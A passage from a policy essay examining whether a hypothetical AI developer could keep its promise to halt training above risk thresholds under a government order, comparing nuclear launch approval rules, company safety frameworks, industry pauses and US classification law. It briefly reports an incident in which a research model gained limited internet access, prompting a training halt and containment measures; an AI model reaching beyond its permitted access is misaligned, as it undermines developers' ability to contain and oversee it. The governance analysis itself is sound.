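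The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. LA-602 partly supports Bethe because it compares energy gains and losses and gives no odds, but its wording is less certain than his.

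Few people knew at the time about the question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The scientists building the bomb raised it, did the calculations and decided that the answer was good enough. There seems to be no record that anyone put the matter to the president or Congress before the test. Time reported that Bethe assured a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but he did so after the bomb had been built. The government kept LA-602 classified until 1973. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told him of a similar fear during the war, but that was not why the German bomb project failed.

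The scientists were right about the atmosphere, and they did the work fairly well. Teller raised the danger himself, even though he was keen to build much bigger bombs, and Bethe attacked his calculations. But the episode doesn't show that a government will obey a limit on its own programme, because the calculations never gave anyone a reason to stop. Calder's test results do give a reason to stop, but they are easier to dispute than a calculation about nitrogen, since the danger from Calder's model depends partly on what its users would do with it.

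### Permission to launch plutonium

The American rules for launching nuclear material into space are a better test because they contain written limits. Some spacecraft carry plutonium-238, whose heat can warm instruments or generate electricity where sunlight is too weak. If the rocket exploded or the spacecraft fell back to Earth, people could inhale the plutonium.

President Kennedy set up an early form of the approval process in the White House's *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963). Agencies had to tell his science adviser about large experiments that might significantly affect the environment, and needed the president's prior approval if the harm might be significant or long-lasting. For experiments with major national security implications, such as atmospheric nuclear tests, the national security adviser chose the review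 procedure case by case.

In June of that year, the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, wrote to NASA that a group of agencies reviewing nuclear launches should be "purely advisory" and should not limit the agencies' control of their own operations. Later presidents kept the reviewers in an advisory role.

In 1977, President Carter replaced Kennedy's order with a directive, PD/NSC-25, which gave nuclear launches a separate procedure. A panel from several agencies reviewed the risks of each mission that carried more than a set amount of radioactive material. The head of the agency sponsoring the mission then asked for the president's approval through the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director could approve the launch or pass the decision to the president.

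NASA measured the amount of radioactive material on a mission against a figure called A2, which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses in its transport rules. At 1,000 times A2, a mission needed White House approval. A single heater unit containing two grams of plutonium dioxide comes to 6,840 times A2, so even a mission carrying just one needed that approval. The generator on a Mars rover comes to about 13 million times A2. But the amount on board determined only who had to approve the launch, and the process had no fixed level of risk above which they had to refuse.

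Presidential approval did not involve much scrutiny either. After interviewing nearly sixty experts, Buenconsejo and colleagues called it "a functional formality". The science office had little time to read the safety material and added no analysis. The earlier stages probably improved safety more, because the risk analysis could lead engineers to change the rocket or the spacecraft.

President Trump replaced this procedure on 20 August 2019 with NSPM-20, a memorandum titled *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. It does set numerical limits on risk, using the rem, a unit of radiation dose. The average American receives about 0.36 rem a year from natural and human sources. A dose of 5 to 25 rem is roughly what a person would get from 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans, according to *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* by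 CSIS, a Washington think tank.

For each mission, the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public should be no higher than:

- 1 in 100 for a dose between 0.025 and 5 rem
- 1 in 10,000 for a dose between 5 and 25 rem
- 1 in 100,000 for a dose above 25 rem

The memorandum also sorts launches into three tiers, which determine who must approve them.

| Tier | Launches covered | Who authorises a government launch |
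|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times A2 | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | Material above 100,000 times A2; reactors using low-enriched uranium; Tier I launches with at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident giving someone 5 to 25 rem | Head of the sponsoring agency, after a review by a board from several agencies |
| III | Launches with at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident giving someone more than 25 rem; reactors using any other nuclear fuel | The president; for launches outside defence and intelligence, the science office director may approve instead |

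Suppose the safety analysis for a NASA mission finds a 1 in 50,000 chance of an accident that would give someone more than 25 rem. That is twice the memorandum's limit of 1 in 100,000, but the mission would fall in Tier III, where the president or the science office director can still approve the launch. The limits are guidelines that officials "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" are met.

Crossing a numerical limit therefore sends the decision up to a named official. This helps because an official who has to sign for a dangerous launch has a reason to ask hard questions and will find it harder to blame somebody else afterwards, but it does not stop a president who wants the launch from approving it.

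The review board can't stop one either. It looks for gaps in the safety analysis and reports to the head of the sponsoring agency, but it doesn't do its own analysis. The agency head can restrict members' participation when national security requires it, after consulting the national security adviser. The memorandum also says it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

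Outsiders have had more leverage under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they propose. Buenconsejo and colleagues found that environmental review was the only part of the approval process they examined that was based on a statute. After citizens sued over nuclear launches, NASA began its environmental reviews earlier to make lawsuits less likely to disrupt missions. But an agency that has studied the harm, as the Act requires, may still decide to go ahead.

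A president can also change which officials must approve a launch. Under the old procedure, a mission with one plutonium heater unit needed White House approval. At 6,840 times A2, such a mission now normally falls in Tier I, where NASA's head can approve it. There were good reasons for the change. The old process took an average of six and a half years and cost about $40 million per mission, including emergency planning. Buenconsejo and colleagues found much of the analysis redundant and couldn't tell whether the time and money made launches safer. Still, the government was relaxing the approval rules for launches it wanted to make.

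The pressure to launch has since grown. In an April memorandum, the White House (2026) told NASA to start a programme to have a reactor ready for launch by 2030, and told the Pentagon to pursue one in space by 2031, if funding allowed. It also told agencies to look for "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval to meet the timetable. Some of the memorandum's suggestions, such as sharing safety analyses between agencies, need not make anything more dangerous. But the science office coordinates the effort, and its director can approve NASA's Tier III launches. If a reactor uses low-enriched uranium and falls in Tier II, the head of NASA or the Pentagon approves the launch while also having a deadline to meet.

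If a government agency absorbed Calder and copied the launch rules, a model above the threshold would go to a cabinet secretary or the president, who could allow training to continue. The agency could truthfully say that it had thresholds, tested against them and took every breach seriously, without having promised to stop training.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stricter rules for a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. Technical staff would have to warn the project's leaders about dangerous capabilities well before a model reached the level at which work must halt. Congress would also give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. The warning requirement is much like the launch rules, and a government could probably accept it. The board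 would be a bigger concession, because neither the bomb project nor the launch rules gave safety reviewers the power to overrule the officials in charge.

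## The promise not to develop or deploy, and an order to continue

In paragraph IV, Calder has promised to stop if its model is above a threshold and no safeguard will bring the risk down, however much somebody wants the model. The paragraph gives nobody the authority to approve an exception, whereas under the American rules for nuclear launches somebody can always approve a mission that exceeds the risk limits. An order to continue therefore conflicts with paragraph IV more directly than with any other part of the Commitments.

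### What paragraph IV requires

The promise's scope depends on a few words. In AGORA's copy of the text, the thresholds are "pre-defined", a signatory may continue only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below them, and it must stop "if mitigations cannot be applied" to keep the risk below them.

A developer that leaves out a workable safeguard still has a residual risk above the threshold, so it must not continue. It therefore matters little whether "cannot" covers only safeguards that don't exist, or also those that a developer finds too expensive or an official has forbidden. If the Pentagon ordered Calder to switch off the filters that kept a model's risk below the threshold, Calder would have to withdraw the model or break its promise.

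The word "would" gives a developer more room, because it allows forecasts. A half-trained model on Calder's own locked-down servers can't yet help an amateur make a pathogen. Calder could reason that the danger arises only on release, and that it will have better safeguards by then. A developer may keep training if it has good grounds to expect that its safeguards will be strong enough for the finished model. Calder has no such grounds, because it has tried every safeguard it has and the risk is still too high, and it can only guess whether it will invent a better one in the next six months.

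Calder can stop without deleting the half-trained model, but if it stores the weights, it must guard them against theft. It should probably be free to continue its safety work, even though teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a kind of training. A literal ban on development would forbid the work most likely to reduce the risk. It makes more sense to read the promise as allowing training that reduces risk without adding dangerous abilities. But a superior who wanted the model could abuse that reading by adding some safety work to an ordinary training run and calling all of it mitigation.

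A finished model that only Calder's staff use is a harder case, because the Commitments do not define "deploy". The word is better read to include internal use, since thieves can steal an internal model and the model itself can misbehave. If it means only release to customers, the model is neither in development nor deployed, and paragraph IV does not cover it. An intelligence agency that had taken over Calder would prefer that narrower reading, but it fits badly with paragraph I, under which signatories assess risks across a model's whole life. At least one signatory also uses the word more broadly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, refers to "internally deployed" models and requires a published analysis of some of them.

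Each signatory judges its own residual risk, so an official who compels Calder to train while it is privately owned can't make that judgment for the company. After a government takeover, the officials' own appointees on Calder's board would make it.

### The contradiction, premise by premise

Suppose Calder has also expressed its pandemic threshold as a number. It will not tolerate a model with a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 or more of causing a pandemic, and it puts the new model's residual risk at 3 in 1,000. The claim that Calder cannot obey both the order and paragraph IV then rests on four premises:

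1. The model's residual risk is above the threshold.
2. No available safeguard would bring the risk below the threshold.
3. The order to continue training is lawful, and Calder must obey it.
4. Paragraph IV binds Calder, and no reading of it allows training to continue in these circumstances.

If all four are true, Calder has to break its promise or disobey the order. An official who wants the model without Calder visibly breaking its promise needs to change or dispute at least one of them.

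**The risk is above the threshold.** The official could ask for a new assessment. Estimates of AI risk are often loose enough that a new one could reach a different result without anyone falsifying anything. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace. Anthropic said in its August risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk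 from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Biological risks are no easier to measure. Anthropic (2026), explaining its February policy rewrite, described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people would provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

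Calder's 3 in 1,000 would therefore be one point in a wide range, perhaps 0.5 to 15 in 1,000. An official could find a competent team that favoured the low end and reported 0.8 in 1,000. Whether that is a real reassessment depends mostly on whether the team chose its method before knowing the answer. In Calder's case nobody disputes the test results, so the official would just be looking for a team that would report a lower number.

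The official could instead leave the estimate unchanged and raise the threshold to 5 in 1,000. Paragraph II does little to prevent this, but paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, and the pre-defined threshold was 1 in 1,000 when the model crossed it. The official might reply that the new threshold is pre-defined for the rest of the training run. If that were enough, the word "pre-defined" would add no constraint, because a developer could define a threshold just before it needed one.

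When a company says that no safeguard is enough, a government may have a reasonable objection, because it can sometimes supply a safeguard that the company can't. Anthropic's February explanation cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND found that the highest security standard it described, aimed at stopping the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Suppose most of Calder's residual risk came from the chance of a foreign intelligence service stealing the weights. If the government moved the model to a secure site and provided counter-intelligence staff, the risk might fall below the threshold, and Calder could then obey the order and keep its promise.

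The same help would do much less if the danger came from legitimate users or from the model's own behaviour. An official who relied on this help would need Calder to reassess the risk with the new protection in place, because moving the servers into a government building isn't evidence that the estimated risk has fallen far enough.

**The order is lawful.** A private company could challenge this premise, because courts have not settled whether the Defense Production Act covers an unfinished model. Anthropic notes that California and New York have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. If a state also required Calder to follow its framework, obeying an order to ignore it would break that state's law. But a valid federal order normally prevails over a conflicting state law, so the dispute would probably still depend on what Congress authorised.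 The premise is much harder to challenge if the developer is inside a federal agency.

Paragraph IV binds Calder and forbids the training. Calder could revise its promise and give public reasons, as the opening passage of the Commitments allows. But the passage only lets a signatory change how it achieves three outcomes, one of which is managing its risks effectively. The minister's wish to have the model is not a way of managing those risks, although better security provided by the minister might be.

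If the order is classified, Calder would have to invent a reason for changing its framework or change it without explanation, and either would violate the Commitments' terms for making changes. If the order is public, Calder could announce that the government had overruled it and that it was withdrawing the promise. That would be honest and would at least let outsiders object, but Calder would still not have kept its promise.

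The official could also claim that the promise bound only the company. That argument works only if the government absorbs Calder into an agency and the company disappears. The order would then not contradict the promise, but the model would still have a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic.

A private developer that has measured its risk honestly and has no prospect of a new safeguard therefore cannot both keep its promise and obey an order to continue. Most ways out of this conflict change a number or a document without reducing the danger. Better protection is the exception, so a government that wants to keep the developer's promise intact should start there.

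### The argument that a rival would be worse

An official might accept all four premises and still argue that Calder should break its promise, because otherwise a more reckless rival will take the lead. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given what others are doing.

Suppose the rival's system would have a 10 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic if it led the field. The rival has a 20% chance of taking the lead if Calder continues and a 60% chance if Calder stops.

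On these numbers, the world is slightly safer if Calder breaks its promise. If Calder continues, the total risk is its own 3 in 1,000 plus 20% of the rival's 10 in 1,000, or 5 in 1,000. If Calder stops, its own risk is gone but 60% of the rival's remains, for a total of 6 in 1,000.

The answer changes if the rival is less dangerous than officials think.

| Rival's risk, per 1,000 | Total if Calder continues | Total if Calder stops | Safer choice |
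|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 | Continue |
| 7.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither |
| 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 | Stop |

Continuing is safer only if the rival's risk, multiplied by how much stopping would raise the rival's chance of leading, is greater than Calder's own risk. Here stopping raises that chance by 40 percentage points, so the rival's risk has to be above 7.5 in 1,000. The result depends just as much on the forecast of the race. If the rival's risk is 10 in 1,000 but stopping raises its chance of leading only from 20% to 45%, the total risk from stopping is 4.5 in 1,000, and stopping is safer.

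The sum also assumes that the rival's system is dangerous only if it leads. If the rival will build and use the system whoever is ahead, then Calder's model adds a second danger, and the totals are 13 for continuing and 10 for stopping. The sum also leaves out the possibility that the rival is hurrying because Calder is, and would slow down if Calder did. However, an official might care who leads for reasons unrelated to pandemics. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues against pausing development altogether, partly because of the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first. People who share that view may accept a higher total risk.

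Paragraph IV still requires Calder to compare its own model's risk, 3 in 1,000, with its own threshold, 1 in 1,000, regardless of the rival's risk. Continuing therefore breaks the promise whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous.

Calder could try to account for the rival in its threshold by promising not to *add* 1 in 1,000 or more to the total risk. That strains the wording of paragraph II, which concerns the risks a model itself poses. It would also let Calder continue in some cases where stopping would be safer. If the rival's risk were 6 in 1,000, the total would be 4.2 in 1,000 if Calder continued and 3.6 in 1,000 if it stopped. Continuing would add only 0.6 in 1,000, so the new threshold would allow it.

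The case for breaking the promise therefore depends on a few estimates, and Calder can check only the risk of its own model, which it can test. The rival's risk and the two chances of the rival leading would come largely from intelligence reports, which officials can classify. The people who want the model would therefore supply the reasons for building it. They could turn "stop" into "continue" by raising their estimate of the rival's risk from 5 to 10, and Calder's staff couldn't tell whether they were right.

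Governments have been badly wrong about rivals before. In the late 1950s, American politicians and some intelligence officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The officials who overestimated the number of Soviet missiles may not have been lying, because it can seem prudent to assume the worst about an enemy when the evidence is poor.

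Assuming the worst is less prudent here because it leads Calder to build something dangerous. The rival's officials can make the same calculation. If each side overestimates the other's risk, both may conclude that continuing is safer when both should have stopped.

Company secrecy already makes outside checking difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR saw the evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to let an outside group do the same with its estimate of a foreign AI programme.

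### How far developers moved without an order

No government had to teach AI companies the argument about rivals. Anthropic put it at the centre of its policy in February 2026.

Anthropic had made one of the clearest promises to stop. It published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

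The February rewrite, version 3.0, replaced that commitment. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

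Anthropic gave other reasons in February. It had found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible without help from others. It had considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy and chose to weaken its promise openly instead.

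Anthropic can now justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how it thinks competitors compare and explain how that affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These checks are useful when executives are in a hurry, but they would be much weaker after a government takeover, because the government could appoint the people whose approval the policy requires.

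An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in some cases. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has fallen behind them.

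The November filing suggests that a model past the threshold may be close. Clear evidence of a lead is harder to find. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If that is right, the duty to delay probably does not apply now and may never apply for long.

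Under government command, officials could have a large say in whether Anthropic's duty to delay applied. If Anthropic had stopped training and believed it was well ahead, an official could show its executives a secret report that a foreign programme was about to catch up. If they believed the report, the duty would end under Anthropic's own rules, and no order would be necessary.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV. Anthropic could now judge that a model's risk was too high, find no adequate safeguard, and still continue because competitors were no better. It announced the change and gave reasons, as the Commitments require. But only one of those reasons, the difficulty of measuring risk, is about the state of the science. The others concern competitors, politics and the limits of what one company can do.

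Anthropic released the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a company is unlikely to rewrite its whole safety policy in response to one meeting.

Critics regard the change as a broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online forum post defending the rewrite, pointed out that Anthropic could have made its original commitment conditional on other companies' behaviour but hadn't, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a Straits Times report on the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, also noted that the company had removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar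 Lawrence Lessig, accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The charge of weakening is fair, but Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, so it did not weaken the pledges quietly.

The post, which gave its writer's personal view and not Anthropic's, argued that the policy had never bound the company. Anthropic could always revise it, and earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of deceit, but it also means that the old promise was weaker than many people thought and that a government would have had less to override.

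Amodei's broader defence is that a careful company at the front of the field can lead others to adopt better practices. He has written that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". This objection affects the sum about Calder and its rival, because if Calder's progress pushes the rival to go faster, continuing may reduce the rival's chance of leading by far less than 40 points.

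OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written clauses about competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its required safeguards if another company developed or released a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

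Calder could not have used that clause to justify obeying its order. Officials only think the rival is close, so there is nothing yet to confirm. If the order were secret, Calder couldn't acknowledge the change. If the rival's risk were 5 in 1,000, continuing would raise the total risk. The clause's conditions are a fairly good list of what a government would have to show before asking a developer to lower its standards because of a rival. They may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

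Google DeepMind left itself more freedom. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than theirs.

An official who wanted one of these companies to continue training might therefore be able to cite the company's own framework. That makes a public clash less likely, because the company could comply without seeming to abandon its principles. But paragraph IV has no clause about competitors, and adding one to a framework does not change what the company agreed to at Seoul.

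### Who could call a pause

The companies have also stopped or delayed work when no rule clearly required it. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. There had been no security incident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Investors did not obviously object to the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

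On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second, broader pause. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

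These examples show that a leading developer can stop for a while and survive, but they are easier cases than Calder's. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident that it could fix with better containment, and lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic delayed the start of a training run, which is cheaper than abandoning one halfway through. Calder would have to stop in the middle of a run, with no date for restarting.

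In each case the company's own leaders decided when to stop and could decide when to resume. Under government command, they might keep the practical ability to stop but lose the authority to do so.

If Calder were a private company under a compulsory order, its chief executive could still halt the run. After an incident like OpenAI's, a short pause would be fairly easy to defend, because the government presumably wants a model that stays contained. A chief executive who stopped because the risk was above Calder's threshold would be violating the order and might face prosecution. Anthropic's six-week delay, which followed no incident, would be hard to justify to an official with a deadline.

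If the state controlled Calder's shares, the chief executive could probably pause training until the board met. The board could then order the chief executive to restart training or appoint a new one who would.

An engineer inside an agency could halt a run without permission only if a superior had delegated that authority. An agency might well delegate it for emergencies, since a model loose on the internet would be a problem for the agency too. But the delegation would probably cover leaks and malfunctions, and would be less likely to cover a model that was working as intended but was too dangerous.

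Governments sometimes want AI companies to stop. US officials made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 in June, and Amodei now wants the government to have the power to temporarily halt advanced AI development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). Such a power could be valuable for a private industry because it would stop a company's competitors at the same time and remove the main excuse for continuing.

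The power would be less reassuring if the government also owned the developer, because the officials responsible for calling a pause would answer to a government that wanted the model. The Pentagon has already told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If they thought a rival was close behind, those officials might allow an eleven-day pause to repair a leak. But Calder's promise requires a pause for as long as the risk stays above the threshold, and the officials could end that pause with another order.

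## Publishing a safety framework under secrecy rules

If Calder resumed training under a secret order, the public might never learn that it had broken its promise to stop. Outsiders can hold a developer to the Commitments only if they can read its framework and find out roughly how its models perform against it. A government that commands the developer can restrict access to both, and a takeover gives the US government much more power to do so.

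### What signatories promised to publish

A signatory to the Commitments promises to publish its safety framework, information about how it has applied the framework to its models, and its reasons for any change of approach. In AGORA's copy of the text, the promises to publish a framework and to explain changes appear in the opening passage without exceptions. Information about particular models falls mainly under paragraph VII, which allows exceptions where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

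Neither exception mentions national secrecy. A government that wanted to hide Calder's test results and still claim that Calder was keeping its promise would therefore have to argue that publishing them would increase risk.

Some test results would plainly be dangerous to publish. If Calder's testers recorded which steps in making a pathogen the model explained correctly, that record would help somebody trying to make one. But nobody could learn anything about pathogens from Calder's overall result, a residual risk of 3 in 1,000 against a threshold of 1 in 1,000, or from the fact that an official ordered training to continue.

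The official might reply that the rival will speed up if it learns about the model, and that a faster race is more dangerous for everyone. This could be right in a particular case, but the same argument would justify hiding almost anything about an advanced model, and paragraph VII would then require very little. "Risk" more naturally means the risk from a signatory's own models, because paragraphs I and II use the word that way.

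The paragraph also allows secrecy only where the harm from publishing is "disproportionate to the societal benefit". That phrase certainly applies to commercial information, and it could grammatically apply to risk as well. If it does, Calder has to weigh the danger of publishing against the public's interest in knowing, which is strong because the government is building something with a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic.

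While Calder is private, the duty to share unpublished details with its home government is a useful safeguard, because someone outside the company sees the worst results. After a government takeover, Calder could satisfy the wording of that duty by reporting to the government that controls it.

The duty would keep some value if Calder also had to inform parts of the government that don't run it, such as Congress. But the Trump administration has been making it harder for companies to talk to Congress. Under a November executive order, federal contractors must report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*). A developer with a defence contract could end up sharing everything with the Pentagon and much less with the lawmakers who oversee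 it.

### What companies have published so far

Secrecy rules can only suppress what developers would otherwise publish, and many developers have published little or nothing. GovAI counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting a framework by February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its own. All twelve are among the twenty signatories, so by that count eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had no framework a year after the deadline they had accepted.

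The twelve frameworks are also rather vague. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

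These scores need careful interpretation. SaferAI based its criteria on a model framework from an earlier paper that shares an author with this study, so a low score partly measures distance from one group's ideal. SaferAI judged what companies had written down, not what they do. Nuclear operators have also had decades to develop their rules.

Some detailed findings matter more here than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. If a government took over one of these companies, the government's appointees could make very different decisions without changing the published framework.

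Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Where a company kept no log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic keeps a log and promises to record every change to its policy in it. The log now lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from this year. The study therefore scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

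Publication is no longer entirely voluntary. SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give a framework to the EU AI Office. Both laws have exceptions for national security, which would matter a good deal after a government takeover.

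### How the United States classifies information

Congress has passed few laws about which information officials may classify. The main rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (National Archives, 2009), which President Obama signed that December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published this September, still treats it as the governing order. Because it is an executive order, a president can replace it without asking Congress.

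Officials may classify a piece of information only if it meets four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for the government.
3. The information concerns one of eight subjects. They include weapons systems, intelligence activities, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities of systems relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.
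4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is "Confidential" if its disclosure would be expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the expected damage is serious and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave.

The results of Calder's pathogen tests would easily meet the condition about subjects, because they concern both advanced technology and weapons of mass destruction. Officials could probably also describe some damage from disclosure. But as long as Calder is private, the condition about ownership protects its results. If Calder tested its own model on its own servers at its own expense, the government neither produced nor owns the results, so officials can't classify them.

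Officials can classify what the government itself produces, such as the results of its own tests on Calder's model or a compulsory order to Calder. If Calder is a private company, it could therefore be free to publish its risk estimate but forbidden to reveal that an official had told it to ignore the estimate.

An official deciding whether to classify something considers whether disclosing it could damage national security, which the order defines as national defence or foreign relations. Unlike the test in paragraph VII, this one does not require the official to weigh that damage against the benefit of informing the public. Under the order, officials may weigh the two only in exceptional cases, when they are considering declassification.

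The order does limit what officials can classify. They should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. They may not classify it to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

Those bans would offer limited help. Breaking a voluntary pledge is not illegal, so an official who classified evidence that Calder had broken paragraph IV would not be concealing a violation of law. The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment fits the case better, since a government would be embarrassed to explain why it had overruled a safety threshold. But that ban depends on the official's purpose, and an official can nearly always cite another purpose, such as keeping information from a rival.

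Outsiders can't do much about a bad classification decision. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. People with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, but the president can overrule the panel. An engineer who took the classified information to a newspaper would risk prosecution.

### What changes after a takeover

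If an agency absorbed Calder, everything its engineers wrote would be information produced by the government, so the condition that had protected Calder's results from classification would no longer protect them. Officials would still have to show that a document concerned an eligible subject and that its disclosure would do damage, but neither is very hard to show for a frontier AI developer. Routine administrative documents would stay unclassified, but officials could argue for classifying most of the research and would usually succeed.

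The position is less clear if the government only buys a controlling stake. Calder's papers would still belong to the company, not its shareholders. The government could argue that appointing the board gives it control of the information. Calder's lawyers could reply that controlling a company is different from controlling each of its documents. The order does not define "control", so either side could be right. The government could avoid the argument by having its new board sign a research contract with the Pentagon, because Calder would then be producing the work *for* the government.

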